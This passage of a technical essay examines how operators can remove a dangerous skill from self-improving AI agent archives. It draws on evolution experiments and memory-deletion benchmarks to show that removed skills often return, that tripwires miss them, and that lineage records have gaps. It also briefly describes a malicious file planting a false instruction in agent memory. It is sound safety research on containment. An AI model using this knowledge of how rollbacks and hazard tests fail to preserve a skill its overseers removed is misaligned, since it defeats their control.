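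EQU did depend on simpler functions as a group. Lenski and colleagues conclude that complex functions evolved by building on simpler ones, provided that selection also favoured the simpler ones. Operators can therefore expect removing one or two stepping stones to do little to prevent rediscovery, and removing many to do more. The comparison is loose, because the experimenters changed which functions were rewarded without altering the organisms. They also studied populations that had never had EQU, whereas a pruned archive comes from a loop that has already produced the dangerous skill.

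Some of the stepping stones looked like failures. In 5 of the 23 populations, the mutation just before EQU made the organism worse. When the experimenters reversed that mutation in the five organisms that had EQU, three of the organisms lost it. Only two organisms in the traced population carried the harmful mutation on its own, yet the eventual winners descended from them. Ferguson and Lalejini report a similar case from an earlier Avida study by Ferguson and colleagues. One harmful mutation, 26 steps before the mutation that produced associative learning, raised the chance of evolving that ability by 64 percentage points. Operators who look for stepping stones among high scorers, or among entries that resemble the dangerous one, would miss entries like these.

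### Re-evolution after an extinction

In a dissertation written under Lenski and Ofria, *Exploring Mass Extinction and Recovery in Communities of Digital Organisms* (2007), Yedid studied populations that had EQU and then lost it, which is closer to the operators' situation. He sharply cut the resources available to Avida communities for a period, which killed most organisms and favoured a particular kind of survivor. He then restored the resources and recorded whether EQU came back.

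Whether EQU evolved after the extinction depended on whether the community had evolved it before. But the new version often appeared in lineages that had never had it. A rollback that removed every descendant of the first EQU organism would have left those lineages in place.

Yedid then ran replays from two kinds of founder. Some came from the family in which EQU had first arisen but could no longer perform it, and the others were survivors whose descendants had re-evolved it. EQU was quite likely to return even when the founder came from a community that had not regained it the first time. Founders whose descendants had re-evolved EQU did not always do better than the others. One community's failure to regain the function was therefore weak evidence that it couldn't. Similarly, if operators resume a cleaned loop once and the skill does not return, that is weak evidence that it can't.

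The organisms often reused a substantial part of the old EQU machinery, though the amount varied widely. A descendant that has lost a skill, and so passes the tripwire, may still carry much of the code for it.

The extinction selected survivors by their ability to live on few resources, without regard to EQU, whereas operators deleting entries would try to remove those closest to the skill. Yedid's replays are therefore better evidence about a clean-up that misses its target than about a precise one.

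### Replaying bacteria from frozen samples

Lenski's laboratory has kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolving since 1988, all from the same ancestor. They feed on glucose, but the liquid they grow in also contains about twelve times as much citrate, which *E. coli* cannot take up when oxygen is present. Just before generation 31,500, one population began to use the citrate.

One plausible explanation was that citrate use needed a single, extremely rare mutation, in which case all ancestors should have been about equally likely to produce it. The other was that earlier mutations had made it easier to evolve, so later ancestors should have been more likely to produce it. The laboratory froze samples every 500 generations, so Blount, Borland and Lenski (*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, 2008) could revive cells from different dates and let them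 evolve again.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original *E. coli* ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. Later clones produced them significantly more often, though still rarely, which points to an enabling mutation by generation 20,000. The ancestor's result puts its rate below about four in ten trillion cells, but doesn't prove that it could never produce a citrate user.

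The timing resembles Population A's. A rollback to the last frozen sample before citrate use would have reached about generation 31,000, when the population had probably already carried an enabling mutation for more than 10,000 generations.

For a later dissertation, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, Blount (2011) sequenced 29 clones and found at least three branches that had coexisted for over 10,000 generations before the new ability appeared. It arose in one branch when a duplication put a silent citrate transporter under the control of a switch active in oxygen. All three branches contained cells that could evolve the ability, some more readily than others, so removing the branch that produced it would have left two others that could.

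A missing part also doesn't always block a route, because another part may take its place. Taylor, Mulley and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary resurrection of flagellar motility via rewiring of the nitrogen regulation system*, deleted the gene that switches on the flagella *Pseudomonas fluorescens* uses to swim. Under strong selection for movement, the bacteria regained flagella within 96 hours. One mutation raised the activity of a related regulator that normally controls nitrogen uptake, and a second redirected that regulator towards the flagellar genes. The genes for building flagella were still there, so the bacteria needed only a new way to turn them on. Similarly, an archive that keeps all the tools for a dangerous skill and loses only the script that calls them may need only a new way to call them.

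### What changes when a language model writes the variations

The replay method works for any loop that has saved states and a test for the skill. Many survivors in a contaminated archive will probably be a small change away from the skill, because these loops also build on what they have stored. The rates from bacteria and Avida don't transfer to AI training loops, and most of the differences make rediscovery more likely in these loops.

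A mutation in Avida alters, adds or removes an instruction at random. A language model can use what it learned in training to write a whole missing component in one edit, so an entry dozens of mutations from a skill may be a single edit away. The model may not need the entry. The ancestor of the citrate users produced no citrate users in trillions of attempts, but a model trained on public code has probably seen network scanners and password crackers and may write one for an agent that has neither. If the loop also trains the model, the skill can persist in its weights.

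To the best of Ferguson and Lalejini's knowledge, every replay experiment so far has used populations that reproduce asexually, in which all the parts of a new ability have to come together in one lineage. But a language model that reads logs or loads several saved skills can combine parts from unrelated entries, so operators who measure only how close each entry is to the dangerous skill would underestimate what the archive can produce.

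However, a rare rediscovery is less likely in a loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which makes only dozens of children in a run, than among bacteria or Avida organisms, which reproduce in huge numbers. A one-in-a-million chance of rediscovery per child is negligible in a run of that size, though it matters a great deal in a flask of bacteria.

No known published study has measured how often a removed skill returns in a loop driven by a language model. Research on agent memory covers part of the problem, namely whether a model can rebuild a deleted item from what remains.

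### Rebuilding a deleted item from its parts

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a secret code, deleted the record containing it and asked for the code. They ran every case twice, once with an agent that saw the code before the record was deleted and once with a matched agent that went through the same steps without seeing it. If the second agent produced the code, it must have guessed it or known it already, so the difference between the two agents' results measures what the deletion left behind.

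In the main test, a memory system had copied the records into a summary before the deletion. After the deletion, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the exact code in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 built from unfamiliar templates. The agents that had never seen the code never produced it. These recoveries aren't surprising, because the summary could still contain the complete code.

A second test removed every complete copy of each code, which consisted of a region, a memorable word and a number, joined by a rule the model could see. The experimenters varied what remained and tested three models on two sets of 104 cases each.

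| What remained in memory | Exact code recovered |
|---|---|
| The complete code | 54–100% |
| All three parts in separate records | 62–99% |
| The region and the word, without the number | 0% |
| Nothing recorded as derived from the deleted record | 0% |

With all three parts available, the models reassembled the code about as well as they read out a complete copy. With the number missing, they never produced the full code, but they still gave both surviving parts in 66% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the set. The joining rule also seems to matter, since Qwen recovered none of 100 codes in an older multi-part set that did not supply every part together with a rule.

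The zero result without the number is a best case for deletion, because nothing in a model's training helps it guess an arbitrary number. A missing piece of software has a purpose, and a model that can see what the other pieces do may be able to write a replacement. It may also be able to recreate the joining rule, since a competent programmer usually knows how to connect two tools. The finding that applies better to an archive is that splitting a skill across several harmless-looking entries gives little protection.

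A control like the never-exposed agents would be useful for loops. Operators could rerun the loop from the cleaned archive, and also run it from its first agent with the same variation operator and no inherited entries. If the skill appears equally often in both runs, the surviving entries aren't contributing much and deleting more of them won't help. If it appears more often from the cleaned archive, the surviving entries are causing the difference.

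Saleh and colleagues also found that a test can miss a recovery. Mistral and Phi-3 scored zero when the instructions asked for one answer format and the scoring program expected another, but Mistral's raw replies contained the code in 77 of 104 cases and Phi-3's in 78. A tripwire that recognises the skill only in its original form could miss its return in the same way.

They also tested what happens when an agent saves a code it has recovered. In one set, Qwen had recovered the code in 76 cases. In a new session, it produced the code again in 64 of those cases without saving and in all 76 after saving. The other two models showed no consistent gain. An open-ended loop normally saves what it finds, so a rediscovered skill that the tripwire misses becomes an entry and a possible parent of later entries.

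### Why clean-ups miss the indirect evidence

*MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) hid 456 invented secrets in long conversations between users and an assistant. In one example, a user asks the assistant to forget that the company hired a firm owned by the chief financial officer's wife. Other messages mention the hiring, the firm's owner, the marriage and the husband's job, and together they reveal the secret although none states it.

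On average, each secret has about eight evidence messages. They form about 16 minimal sets, each just large enough to reveal the secret. Call these sets $E_1,\dots,E_m$, let $D$ be the messages that state the secret outright, and let $X$ be everything deleted. The deletion succeeds if

$$D\subseteq X\quad\text{and}\quad X\cap E_j\neq\varnothing\ \text{ for every } j$$

The deletion has to remove every direct statement and at least one message from every set. The smallest group of evidence messages that includes at least one from each set is called a minimal cut. It averages three messages and never exceeds five, because several sets often share a message. The same may be true of archives, in which case operators might not have to delete every stepping stone. If every known route to the skill ran through at least one of three entries, removing those three would break them all.

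The surviving evidence is hard to find. When the experimenters deleted only the direct statement of a secret and gave the model all the remaining evidence, the secret was recoverable in 85–99% of cases. They then searched the memory with the user's deletion request, took the 20 best matches and had a language model choose ten more messages to delete. Ten deletions are enough for every secret in the benchmark if the right messages are chosen, but 39–76% of the secrets remained recoverable, depending on the memory system and the model.

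Most of the failures came from the search, because the 20 candidates contained only about half of a secret's evidence. In a smaller comparison, deleting all 20 lowered recovery by at most 6.5 percentage points more than deleting the chosen ten. Widening the search to 60 candidates, while still deleting only ten, lowered it by 12.5 to 23.9 points.

Secrets that depended on a chain of relationships, like the one about the officer's wife, needed the fewest deletions (2.7 on average) and survived the clean-up most often. In the simplest memory system, 67–73% of them remained recoverable, compared with 1–18% of secrets that depended on adding up several values. The evidence for a chain shares names with the deletion request but little of its wording. Stepping stones are probably hard to find for a similar reason. A search of the archive for "network intrusion" would find intrusion tools but could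 easily miss a general remote-session manager that those tools depend on.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues also compared what a model could infer from all the surviving evidence with what the assistant produced through its own search. After the ten deletions, the assistant with the simplest memory answered correctly in 8–11% of cases, but the same models succeeded in 41–46% when given the evidence directly. An open-ended loop has the same gap between the entries it stores and those it currently uses. A short replay may bring nothing back only because the selection rule rarely picks the relevant entries, and a change in tasks or scores could later make it pick them more often.

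These percentages are not estimates for a training loop, because a model can infer a fact in one reading but has to build a working skill, often over several rounds.

### The chance of return in an archive of 200 entries

A small invented example shows how the surviving entries and the variation operator combine. The dangerous skill needs two components and a final step that joins them. The archive holds 200 entries:

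- 5 have the skill;
- 30 have both components and are one step away;
- 70 have one component and are two steps away;
- 95 have neither component.

The loop makes one child per iteration and picks each parent uniformly from the archive. When the parent is one step away from the skill, 1% of children gain it. When the parent is two steps away, 2% of children gain the missing component and become one-step entries. The archive stays at 200 entries because the operators fill any gaps with harmless entries that have neither component. Each new one-step entry replaces one of these harmless entries. The loop can then pick the new entry as a parent, but any of its children that don't gain the skill don't become one-step entries.

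Suppose the operators prune only the 5. In each iteration, the chance that the loop picks one of the 30 and completes the final step is

$$\frac{30}{200}\times 0.01=0.0015$$

Over 200 iterations this gives

$$1-(1-0.0015)^{200}\approx 25.9\%$$

The 70 two-step entries add a slower route. They produce new one-step entries at a rate of $70/200\times 0.02=0.007$ per iteration, which makes 1.4 by the end of the run and about 0.7 on average during it. Each of these has a $1/200\times 0.01=0.00005$ chance per iteration of leading to the skill, so the slower route contributes

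$$0.7\times 0.00005\times 200=0.007$$

or 0.7%. The two routes together give $1-(1-0.259)(1-0.007)$, or about 26%. If the operators also remove the 30 one-step entries, only the slower route remains, and the chance of return drops to about 1%.

Now suppose that the variation operator can also write the skill unaided in 0.1% of children, whatever the parent. That alone gives

$$1-(1-0.001)^{200}\approx 18.1\%$$

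This route stays open after every rollback, so the figures become $1-(1-0.264)(1-0.181)\approx 40\%$ after pruning and $1-(1-0.007)(1-0.181)\approx 19\%$ after removing the 30 as well.

| Rollback | Operator needs surviving entries | Operator can also write the skill unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Prune the 5 | 26% | 40% |
| Also remove the 30 | 1% | 19% |
| Restart the loop | 0% | 18% |

Removing the 30 entries lowers the chance of rediscovery in both columns. A restart lowers it by only one more percentage point and discards the other 165 entries. The restart figures are lower limits because they leave out any stepping stones that the new loop would build.

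The advantage of removing the 30 shrinks with time. Over 1,000 iterations without unaided writing, the chance of return is about 81% after pruning and 16% after removing the 30. The latter was 0.7% at 200 iterations, so it rose more than twentyfold in a run five times as long, because new one-step entries keep accumulating. Operators who clean an archive once and let the loop run on therefore face a risk that grows faster than the number of iterations.

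The chance of return also depends on how many of the 30 the operators find. Each one they miss adds roughly one percentage point over 200 iterations. The candidate searches in *MEMCUT* reached about half of the evidence. If the operators also found only half, the chance of return, excluding unaided writing, would be about 15%.

The example assumes the loop picks parents without regard to score or novelty. If the loop instead favoured one-step entries two to one, the 26% after pruning would rise to about 41%. Novelty search could produce this bias because it rewards candidates that fall in the gap left by the deletion.

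## Rolling back a whole lineage

To roll back a lineage, operators have to find when the dangerous skill first appeared, trace the entries derived from it, choose the ancestor at which to cut, and delete or rebuild everything below the cut.

Operators should quarantine the suspect entries before deleting anything. Chen and colleagues recommend capturing the lineage first, because an early deletion can destroy the evidence needed to reconstruct what happened.

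### Dating the crossing

Suppose a tripwire flags an agent at iteration 200, and the operators have saved a snapshot every ten iterations. They can find the crossing, the point at which the loop first passed the hazard threshold, with the same bisection search that locates a jump in potentiation. They test the snapshot from iteration 100 first, then keep halving the range that contains the crossing. They need at most five tests to narrow it down to ten iterations.

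How much work bisection saves depends on what it takes to test a snapshot. With a skill library, a single agent can load the whole library, so each snapshot needs one round of tests. With an archive of separate agents, testing a snapshot means testing every agent in it. If the archive never discards anything, the operators may as well test all the current agents once and look up the oldest one that fails. Bisection is still useful along a single line of descent. If the flagged agent has 15 ancestors, the operators can find the first agent in that line with the skill in four tests, but another lineage may have acquired the skill earlier.

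Bisection also assumes that a skill stays in the archive once it has appeared. In a MAP-Elites grid, a better agent can displace the dangerous one, and the skill may reappear later in a relative. The search could then settle on the second appearance and leave descendants of the first in place.

If the test misses the skill in an old snapshot, the estimated crossing moves later and dangerous entries remain after the rollback. A false alarm moves the estimate earlier, and the only harm is that the rollback discards good work. A test that misses the skill one time in five would miss it three times in a row less than 1% of the time if the runs were independent, but repeated runs of the same test often fail for the same reason. The original tripwire has usually passed or skipped the older entries already, so operators need a more thorough test to date the crossing.

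### Tracing the descendants

A record of descent is easiest to picture as a network, with an arrow from one entry to another whenever the first helped to produce the second. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, a method for repairing the stored memory of AI agents, define the affected set as

$$C(F)=\operatorname{Reach}(F;E^{\text{inf}})$$

where $F$ is the set of bad entries and $E^{\text{inf}}$ is the set of arrows. In words, the affected set is $F$ plus everything that can be reached from it by following arrows. They leave similarity links, which help an agent search its memory, out of the calculation. Two entries can look alike although neither influenced the other, and a descendant may look nothing like its source.

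In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the network is close to a simple family tree, because each edit draws on a single parent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that can also learn across lineages. The system picks two agents from different lineages that attempted the same task, at least one of them unsuccessfully. It shows both runs to the agent chosen for improvement, which looks for useful differences and edits its own code. The archive then attaches the child only to the edited agent's lineage.

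If the other agent had a dangerous skill, the child could pick it up from the log, and a rollback of the other agent's lineage would miss the child. Comparing source code might not reveal the connection, because the system doesn't copy files between agents and the child contains a fresh implementation of whatever the editing agent saw. To trace the child, operators need a record of which runs were in the editing agent's prompt when it wrote the child's code.

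The same system keeps a shared pool of tasks that any agent has failed and tests other agents on those tasks more often, so a failure in one lineage changes the tasks that other lineages face. Developers have a good reason to accept these links between lineages. With the whole system in place, agents built on the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B improved from 50.8% to 93.3% on the Polyglot programming exercises.

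Lineages mix in other ways too. POET copies agents from one obstacle course to another, so one agent's descendants can spread across many tasks. Some program-search loops prompt a language model with several stored programs to write a better one, so the new program has several parents even if the archive records only one.

Agents can also share experience directly. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software for running coding agents over long periods. The agents save memories, skills, prompt notes and descriptions of helper agents. A saved item normally belongs to one session, but an agent can make it global so that later sessions can use it. Agents can also send messages to their parent, children and siblings. The software keeps versions of each saved item and the reason for each change, so the item can be rolled back. Rolling it back doesn't undo what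 other agents wrote after reading it. Operators could trace the influence further using the software's logs of messages and model calls, but they would have to work out which messages mattered.

Even small gaps in the record can leave many affected items in service after a repair, as Zhao and colleagues found when they removed some of the arrows.

| Arrows missing from the record | Affected items still in service |
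|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

One missing arrow can hide everything downstream of it. If a single chain of 20 arrows connected an entry to the bad source, losing 1% of all arrows at random would have an 18% chance of breaking the chain ($1-0.99^{20}$), and losing 5% would have a 64% chance. These are close to the measured figures, though real records also contain shorter chains and alternative routes.

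Recording everything an agent had in view when it wrote a skill would close the gaps, but it would also list too many ancestors. If an agent reads a library of 100 skills before writing a new one, the new skill counts as a descendant of all 100. Deleting one old skill and its descendants could then mean deleting nearly everything that came later. Operators could narrow the deletion by rerunning the writing step without the suspect skill in view. If the agent produces much the same result, the suspect skill probably made little difference.

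The agents should not be able to edit the record. *ElephantAgent* (2026) proposes using trusted hardware to protect a ledger of authorised changes to an agent's stored state. The ledger exposes tampering from outside the normal process and lets operators audit the history and return to a known good state. It can't show influences that nobody recorded.

Chen and colleagues conclude that any claim of recovery covers only the descendants that operators have discovered. They want such claims to list which descendants the operators repaired and tested, and which they couldn't reach. Attack research supports this conclusion, since harmful content can lie dormant in an agent's memory and resurface through material derived from it.

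### Choosing where to cut

Once operators have the lineage, they can cut at the first dangerous entry or at an earlier ancestor that made the skill easier to reach. Cutting at the first dangerous entry removes a skill that exists now, and a hazard test can show which entries have it. Cutting earlier also removes harmless entries because the loop might rebuild the skill from them, and a hazard test can't justify that.

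For example, an archive might hold 100 entries at iteration 200. The first dangerous entry, D, appeared at iteration 160 and has 6 stored descendants. One of D's ancestors, A, appeared at iteration 60 and introduced a general tool for controlling remote machines. A has 45 stored descendants, including D and D's 6 descendants.

| Cut at | Entries removed | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| D | 7 | A, its 38 other descendants and 54 entries outside A's lineage |
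| A | 46 | The 54 entries outside A's lineage |

Moving the cut from D back to A is worthwhile if

$$(q_D-q_A)\,H > V_A-V_D$$

where $q_D$ and $q_A$ are the chances that the skill returns after each cut, $H$ is the harm if it does, and $V_D$ and $V_A$ are the values of the entries lost. Suppose every entry is worth one unit and the harm is worth 500. If the earlier cut lowers the chance of return from 30% to 20%, it saves 50 units of expected harm and costs 39 additional entries, so the operators should cut at A. If it lowers the chance only to 25%, it saves 25 units and they should cut at D. Few operators could put a convincing number on $H$, but they can at least compare how many more entries each cut removes and how much safety it buys.

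Replays can estimate both chances. If the variation operator can write the skill unaided, $q_A$ will be almost as high as $q_D$, and the earlier cut won't be worthwhile.

An early cut discards especially many agents when it removes an ancestor with many descendants. A cut at the DGM's agent 24, for example, would have removed a burst of later agents.

Sometimes there is no single ancestor to cut at. A dangerous skill may combine two harmless ones from separate lineages. Removing either lineage would then break the combination but leave the other harmless skill. The population may also have become more likely to produce the dangerous skill without any change in the lineage that eventually produced it, as happened in one of Ferguson and Lalejini's replay experiments. A cut anywhere along that lineage might then achieve little.

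### A skill library that got worse as it grew

*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of what removing a lineage recovers. The experiment used a coding agent that wrote down what it had learned as skills. In each of five rounds, the agent attempted 50 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2 with its whole skill library in the prompt. It then wrote new skills based on its attempts, and all of them went into the library. Each task ran three times. The language model, Hy3, stayed the same throughout.

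| Round | Skills in library | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 46% |
| 1 | 35 | 48% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% |

Performance peaked at 62.3% and fell to 50.0%, a loss of 12.3 points. Shang and colleagues attribute this to bad skills that misled the agent directly and also shaped the skills it wrote later. Deleting the eight harmful source skills they identified in the final library recovered 1.7 points. An idealised clean-up also removed those skills' descendants, using information about descent that existing skill libraries don't keep. This recovered another 5.0 points, leaving 5.6 unrecovered.

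One chain began in round 3, when the agent wrote a skill for resolving conflicts in Git, a version-control program. In round 4 it wrote two more skills based on that one, for merging and rebasing code. Both stayed in the library after the original skill was gone, and the agent kept failing four of seven Git tasks in a separate test set.

The direction of these results is plausible, but the sizes are very uncertain. With only 50 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals are about 30 points wide. The 1.7 points equal two or three of the 150 task runs, and the 5.0 points equal seven or eight. The timing of the peak is also unclear, because the paper's scores for easy, medium and hard tasks imply 62% in round 2 and 60% in round 3, the reverse of the stated totals. Shang and colleagues accept that comparisons between single rounds are weak and base their argument on the whole curve's rise and fall.

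The paper also reports that deleting the sources recovered 17% of the loss, a figure based on rounded values (2 points out of 12). The more precise values, 1.7 out of 12.3, give 14%.

A version that tested skills before adding them to the library kept improving and reached 72% in round 5 with 37 skills.

The experiment measured task performance, but operators of a contaminated archive are worried about danger. Selection by score tends to remove skills that make an agent worse at its tasks, but it may favour a dangerous one. The result that carries over best is that an agent can pass on a bad skill by reading it and working parts of it into new ones.

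### Testing the claim of irreversibility

The skill library that Shang and colleagues tested had only ever grown, so its final version still contained the round-3 library. Deleting the 74 skills added in rounds 4 and 5 would leave the same 105 skills that had solved 62% of the tasks. Shang and colleagues call the contamination "structurally irreversible" and argue that no later clean-up can restore the state before the decline, but they measured the effect of deleting selected skills from the final library. They also compare this filtered library with stopping at round 3, which gives the same result as reloading the round-3 library.

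Only the skill library carries damage from one round to the next in the described set-up, since the model's weights don't change. The missing 5.6 points must therefore come from harmful skills the idealised clean-up left in, useful skills it took out, or chance. None of these would prevent operators from reloading the earlier library.

The paper defines a descendant as any skill that the agent wrote with the source in view, which leads to the same conclusion. The whole library was in view, so all 74 skills from rounds 4 and 5 descend from any source written in round 3. Removing that source and its full lineage would leave the round-3 library minus one skill. The main text doesn't state how many skills the idealised clean-up removed, so it is hard to tell how closely the clean-up followed this definition.

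Reloading an earlier version discards all the work done since. In this experiment the operators would have lost little, because the later rounds had lowered the score. But if a loop has found useful new skills since that version, reloading removes them along with the dangerous one.

The best-scoring snapshot isn't necessarily clean either. The round-3 library already contains the Git skill, which the agent wrote in that round. But the agent could see only the round-2 library while writing the round-3 skills, so none of the others is based on the Git skill. Operators could therefore reload round 3 and delete that one skill. If they found the problem after round 5 and deleted only the Git skill, its influence on later skills would remain.

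### Rebuilding descendants

Deleting a lineage also discards harmless material that descends from a bad entry. A method from research on agent memory can save some of it by withdrawing the descendants and rebuilding them from clean inputs.

Uyar, in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, tested this in a small self-published study. In one case, an agent read a malicious file and saved two notes. One was a false instruction about where to look up travel reimbursements, and the other was a correct fact about meal allowances. Deleting everything derived from the file would have removed both. Uyar's system needs a record of the inputs to every saved item. After someone identifies the bad source, it works as follows:

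1. It revokes every saved item that descends from the source.
2. It reruns the steps that wrote those items, without the revoked material.
3. If it can't safely rerun a step on its own, it restores an earlier checkpoint and replays everything since.

In the travel case, the system revoked four items and reran two writing steps. The agent stopped following the false instruction and retained the information about the meal allowance.

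The main comparison used eight task sequences and two kinds of memory, with a fixed program standing in for the language model. These are the results for openly worded malicious instructions:

| Recovery method | Bad instruction still works | Accuracy on harmless facts | Model calls after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always | 0% | 8 |
| Delete the source, reset everything, or revoke without rerunning | Never | 0% | 8 |
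| Restore a checkpoint and replay everything since | Never | 75% | 17 |
| Selective replay, memory kept as separate notes | Never | 75% | 9 |
| Selective replay, memory kept as a running summary | Never | 75% | 17 |

Doing nothing also took 8 calls, so selective replay seems to have added only one call, while full replay added nine. With a running summary, selective replay saved nothing because the system always fell back on the checkpoint. Uyar then tried two of the sequences on a real model, Qwen2.5-14B, running each three times. The bad instruction kept working in all six runs without recovery. With selective replay, it stopped working in all six, and the agent remembered the harmless facts. This second test didn't include checkpoint restoration.

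The method depends on knowing the source, having complete records, and getting the same output when a step is rerun on the same inputs. An open-ended loop will often fail the last condition because a language model may write a different child each time.

Direct descent is another obstacle. A step that writes a memory usually has several inputs and can run without one of them, but a child in the DGM is an edited copy of its parent, so if the operators delete the parent's code, there is nothing left to edit. They could instead apply the later edits to the last clean ancestor, much as programmers move changes from one version of a program to another. Some edits would no longer fit, and every rebuilt agent would need testing. At the DGM's pace of about four hours per iteration, rebuilding 20 agents one after another would take about 80 hours. No one is known to have published an attempt at this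 in an open-ended loop.

### Deciding what is worth rebuilding

Zhao and colleagues treat repair as a selection problem. Their system withdraws every affected item at once, so that agents can't use any of them while the repair is under way. It then works out which items it could rebuild, what each would cost and which others each one needs. It chooses the set that solves

$$\max_x \sum_i (w_i-\lambda c_i)\,x_i\qquad\text{with } x_i\le x_j \text{ whenever item } i \text{ needs item } j$$

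Here $x_i$ is 1 if the system rebuilds item $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $w_i$ is the item's value, $c_i$ is its cost, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters.

Suppose two skills, B and C, both need a shared helper program, A, and let $\lambda=1$. A is worth 2 and takes 5 units of resources to rebuild, so rebuilding it alone loses 3. B is worth 6, C is worth 4, and each takes 2 units to rebuild, for gains of 4 and 2. If we judged each item separately, we would reject A and so lose B and C as well. Rebuilding all three gives a net gain of 3.

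With many items, there are too many combinations to check one by one, so Zhao and colleagues model the problem as a network of pipes. Each item with a gain has a pipe from a source, and each item with a loss has a pipe to a sink. The capacity of each pipe equals the size of the gain or loss. Pipes that can't be cut run from each item to the items it needs. A standard algorithm finds the set of pipes with the smallest total capacity that, when cut, stops all flow from source to sink. The items still connected to the source are the ones to rebuild. In the example, A's pipe to the sink has a capacity of 3, while the pipes from the source to B and C have a total capacity of 6. The algorithm therefore cuts A's pipe, which leaves all three items connected to the source, so all three are rebuilt.

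The method was tested on two benchmarks. ToolBench contains records of agents using software interfaces, and MemoryArena contains long sequences of tasks that rely on memory. In these tests, a source could be deleted, corrected or affected by a change to a tool's interface.

| Benchmark and event | Rebuilt by MemoRepair | Rebuilt when attempting every repair | Cost compared with attempting every repair |
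|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, deletion | 22.4% | 24.6% | 61% |
| ToolBench, correction | 45.1% | 48.8% | 57% |
| ToolBench, interface change | 36.5% | 38.7% | 66% |
| MemoryArena, deletion | 5.1% | 5.5% | 62% |
| MemoryArena, correction | 33.1% | 35.6% | 76% |
| MemoryArena, interface change | 17.0% | 18.4% | 64% |

The percentages rebuilt are shares of only the items that the system had a possible way to repair. MemoRepair kept over 90% of the successful repairs at 57–76% of the cost. But removing a dangerous skill is most like the deletion cases, where even attempting every repair rebuilt few items. On MemoryArena, most affected records and final answers needed the deleted source as an input. The descendants of a dangerous agent may be equally hard to rebuild because they inherited its dangerous code.

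With complete records, no affected item stayed in service, because the design withdraws all of them before starting. Six existing memory systems, which lack such a step, left between 69.8% and 94.3% of affected items available.

A check of format alone passed 88.6% of faulty rebuilt items, and a check of task performance alone passed 29.8%. The full set of checks passed none. For a dangerous skill, operators would have to add a hazard test, because an item can have the right format, perform well and still be dangerous.

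### Undoing changes to a running agent

The DGM saves each modified agent as a separate copy, so its operators can go back to a parent by loading the parent's code. Other systems change a running agent in place, and their operators have to reverse the change. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied how often such reversals work.

In one experiment, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was given 600 tasks that involved improving an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools, settings and other software around its language model. For each change, the model also wrote a program to undo it. The change improved the harness in 478 tasks, but the undo program failed the recovery test in 197 of those, so the model could not reliably reverse about 41% of its improvements.

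The difficulty is that a change can destroy the information needed to undo it. Suppose an agent raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60. The new settings contain only the 60, so the undo program needs a copy of the old value from before the change. If the timeout setting didn't exist before, the program should delete it instead. The right way to undo the same edit therefore depends on the state in which the agent made it. In symbols, the recovered state is

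$$\hat s=u\bigl(m(s),\,w(s),\,r\bigr)$$

where $s$ is the original state, $m$ is the change, $w(s)$ is the information saved beforehand, $r$ is a receipt for anything the change created, such as a network connection, and $u$ is the undo program. The recovery test ran this sequence from many different starting states and compared $\hat s$ with $s$. To pass, a program had to succeed in at least 19 of 20 cases in each of two hidden sets of states. One set resembled the states used during development, and the other differed from them more.

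Sah and colleagues then gave the model up to four attempts to repair each of the 197 failures. It repaired none with general feedback and a basic set of undo commands, which covered settings, prompts, tools and routing but couldn't restore files or the order of processing steps. With a richer set that could restore both, it repaired 180. Better feedback also helped. Of the 48 failures that the basic commands were sufficient to fix, the model repaired 38 when told exactly which parts of the state were wrong. Richer commands and better feedback also helped a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, in a smaller test.

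A simpler method did even better than EvoUndo. The experimenters saved a copy of the parts that each change affected and later restored that copy. This worked in all 300 tests where other changes had affected different parts of the harness, compared with 243 for EvoUndo, and in 159 of the 300 where other changes had affected the same part, compared with 131. EvoUndo also failed in every test where the saved copy failed.

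Overlapping changes are therefore difficult for both methods. If a harmless edit builds on a dangerous one in the same file, restoring the old file may remove both. Operators of an archive face this problem wherever agents share something, such as a memory or a set of tools.

### Selective removal or an earlier snapshot

Operators who restore a complete snapshot don't have to trace a dangerous entry's descendants. They only need to know when the first dangerous entry appeared. An entry can influence only what comes after it, so a snapshot from before that date contains none of its descendants, whether or not anyone recorded them.

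Restoring a snapshot discards all later work, including work in unrelated lineages. In the example with 100 entries, D appeared at iteration 160, so the last clean snapshot is from iteration 150. If the loop stores one entry every two iterations, restoring that snapshot at iteration 200 loses 25 entries. Only 7 of them are D and its descendants. The other 18 are harmless entries that a lineage rollback would keep. If the tripwire had not caught the skill until iteration 500, restoring the same snapshot would lose 175 entries.

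A snapshot is therefore the better choice when detection is quick or the records are poor. Selective removal becomes more attractive as detection takes longer, provided the records are nearly complete. The limited evidence favours snapshots on reliability. Saved copies worked better than EvoUndo's custom undo programs. In the skill-library experiment, the round-3 library had scored 62.3%, while the idealised lineage clean-up reached only 56.7%.

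Operators can also combine the two methods by restoring the snapshot from iteration 150 and then readmitting each later entry only if the record shows a complete ancestry with no link to D and the entry passes the hazard test. In the example, they could recover up to 18 entries this way. The advantage over ordinary lineage removal is that entries with incomplete ancestry records stay out. Lineage removal would keep them because nothing in the record connects them to D. A descendant of D could still get through if its record is complete but wrong.

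The snapshot has to cover everything the loop reads, including its logs. In Karten and colleagues' software, starting a new branch from an earlier point doesn't delete the old event history, so operators would have to block the restored agents from reading it.

A complete snapshot also returns the environment generator to its earlier state, which selective removal doesn't do.

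## Rewinding the environment generator

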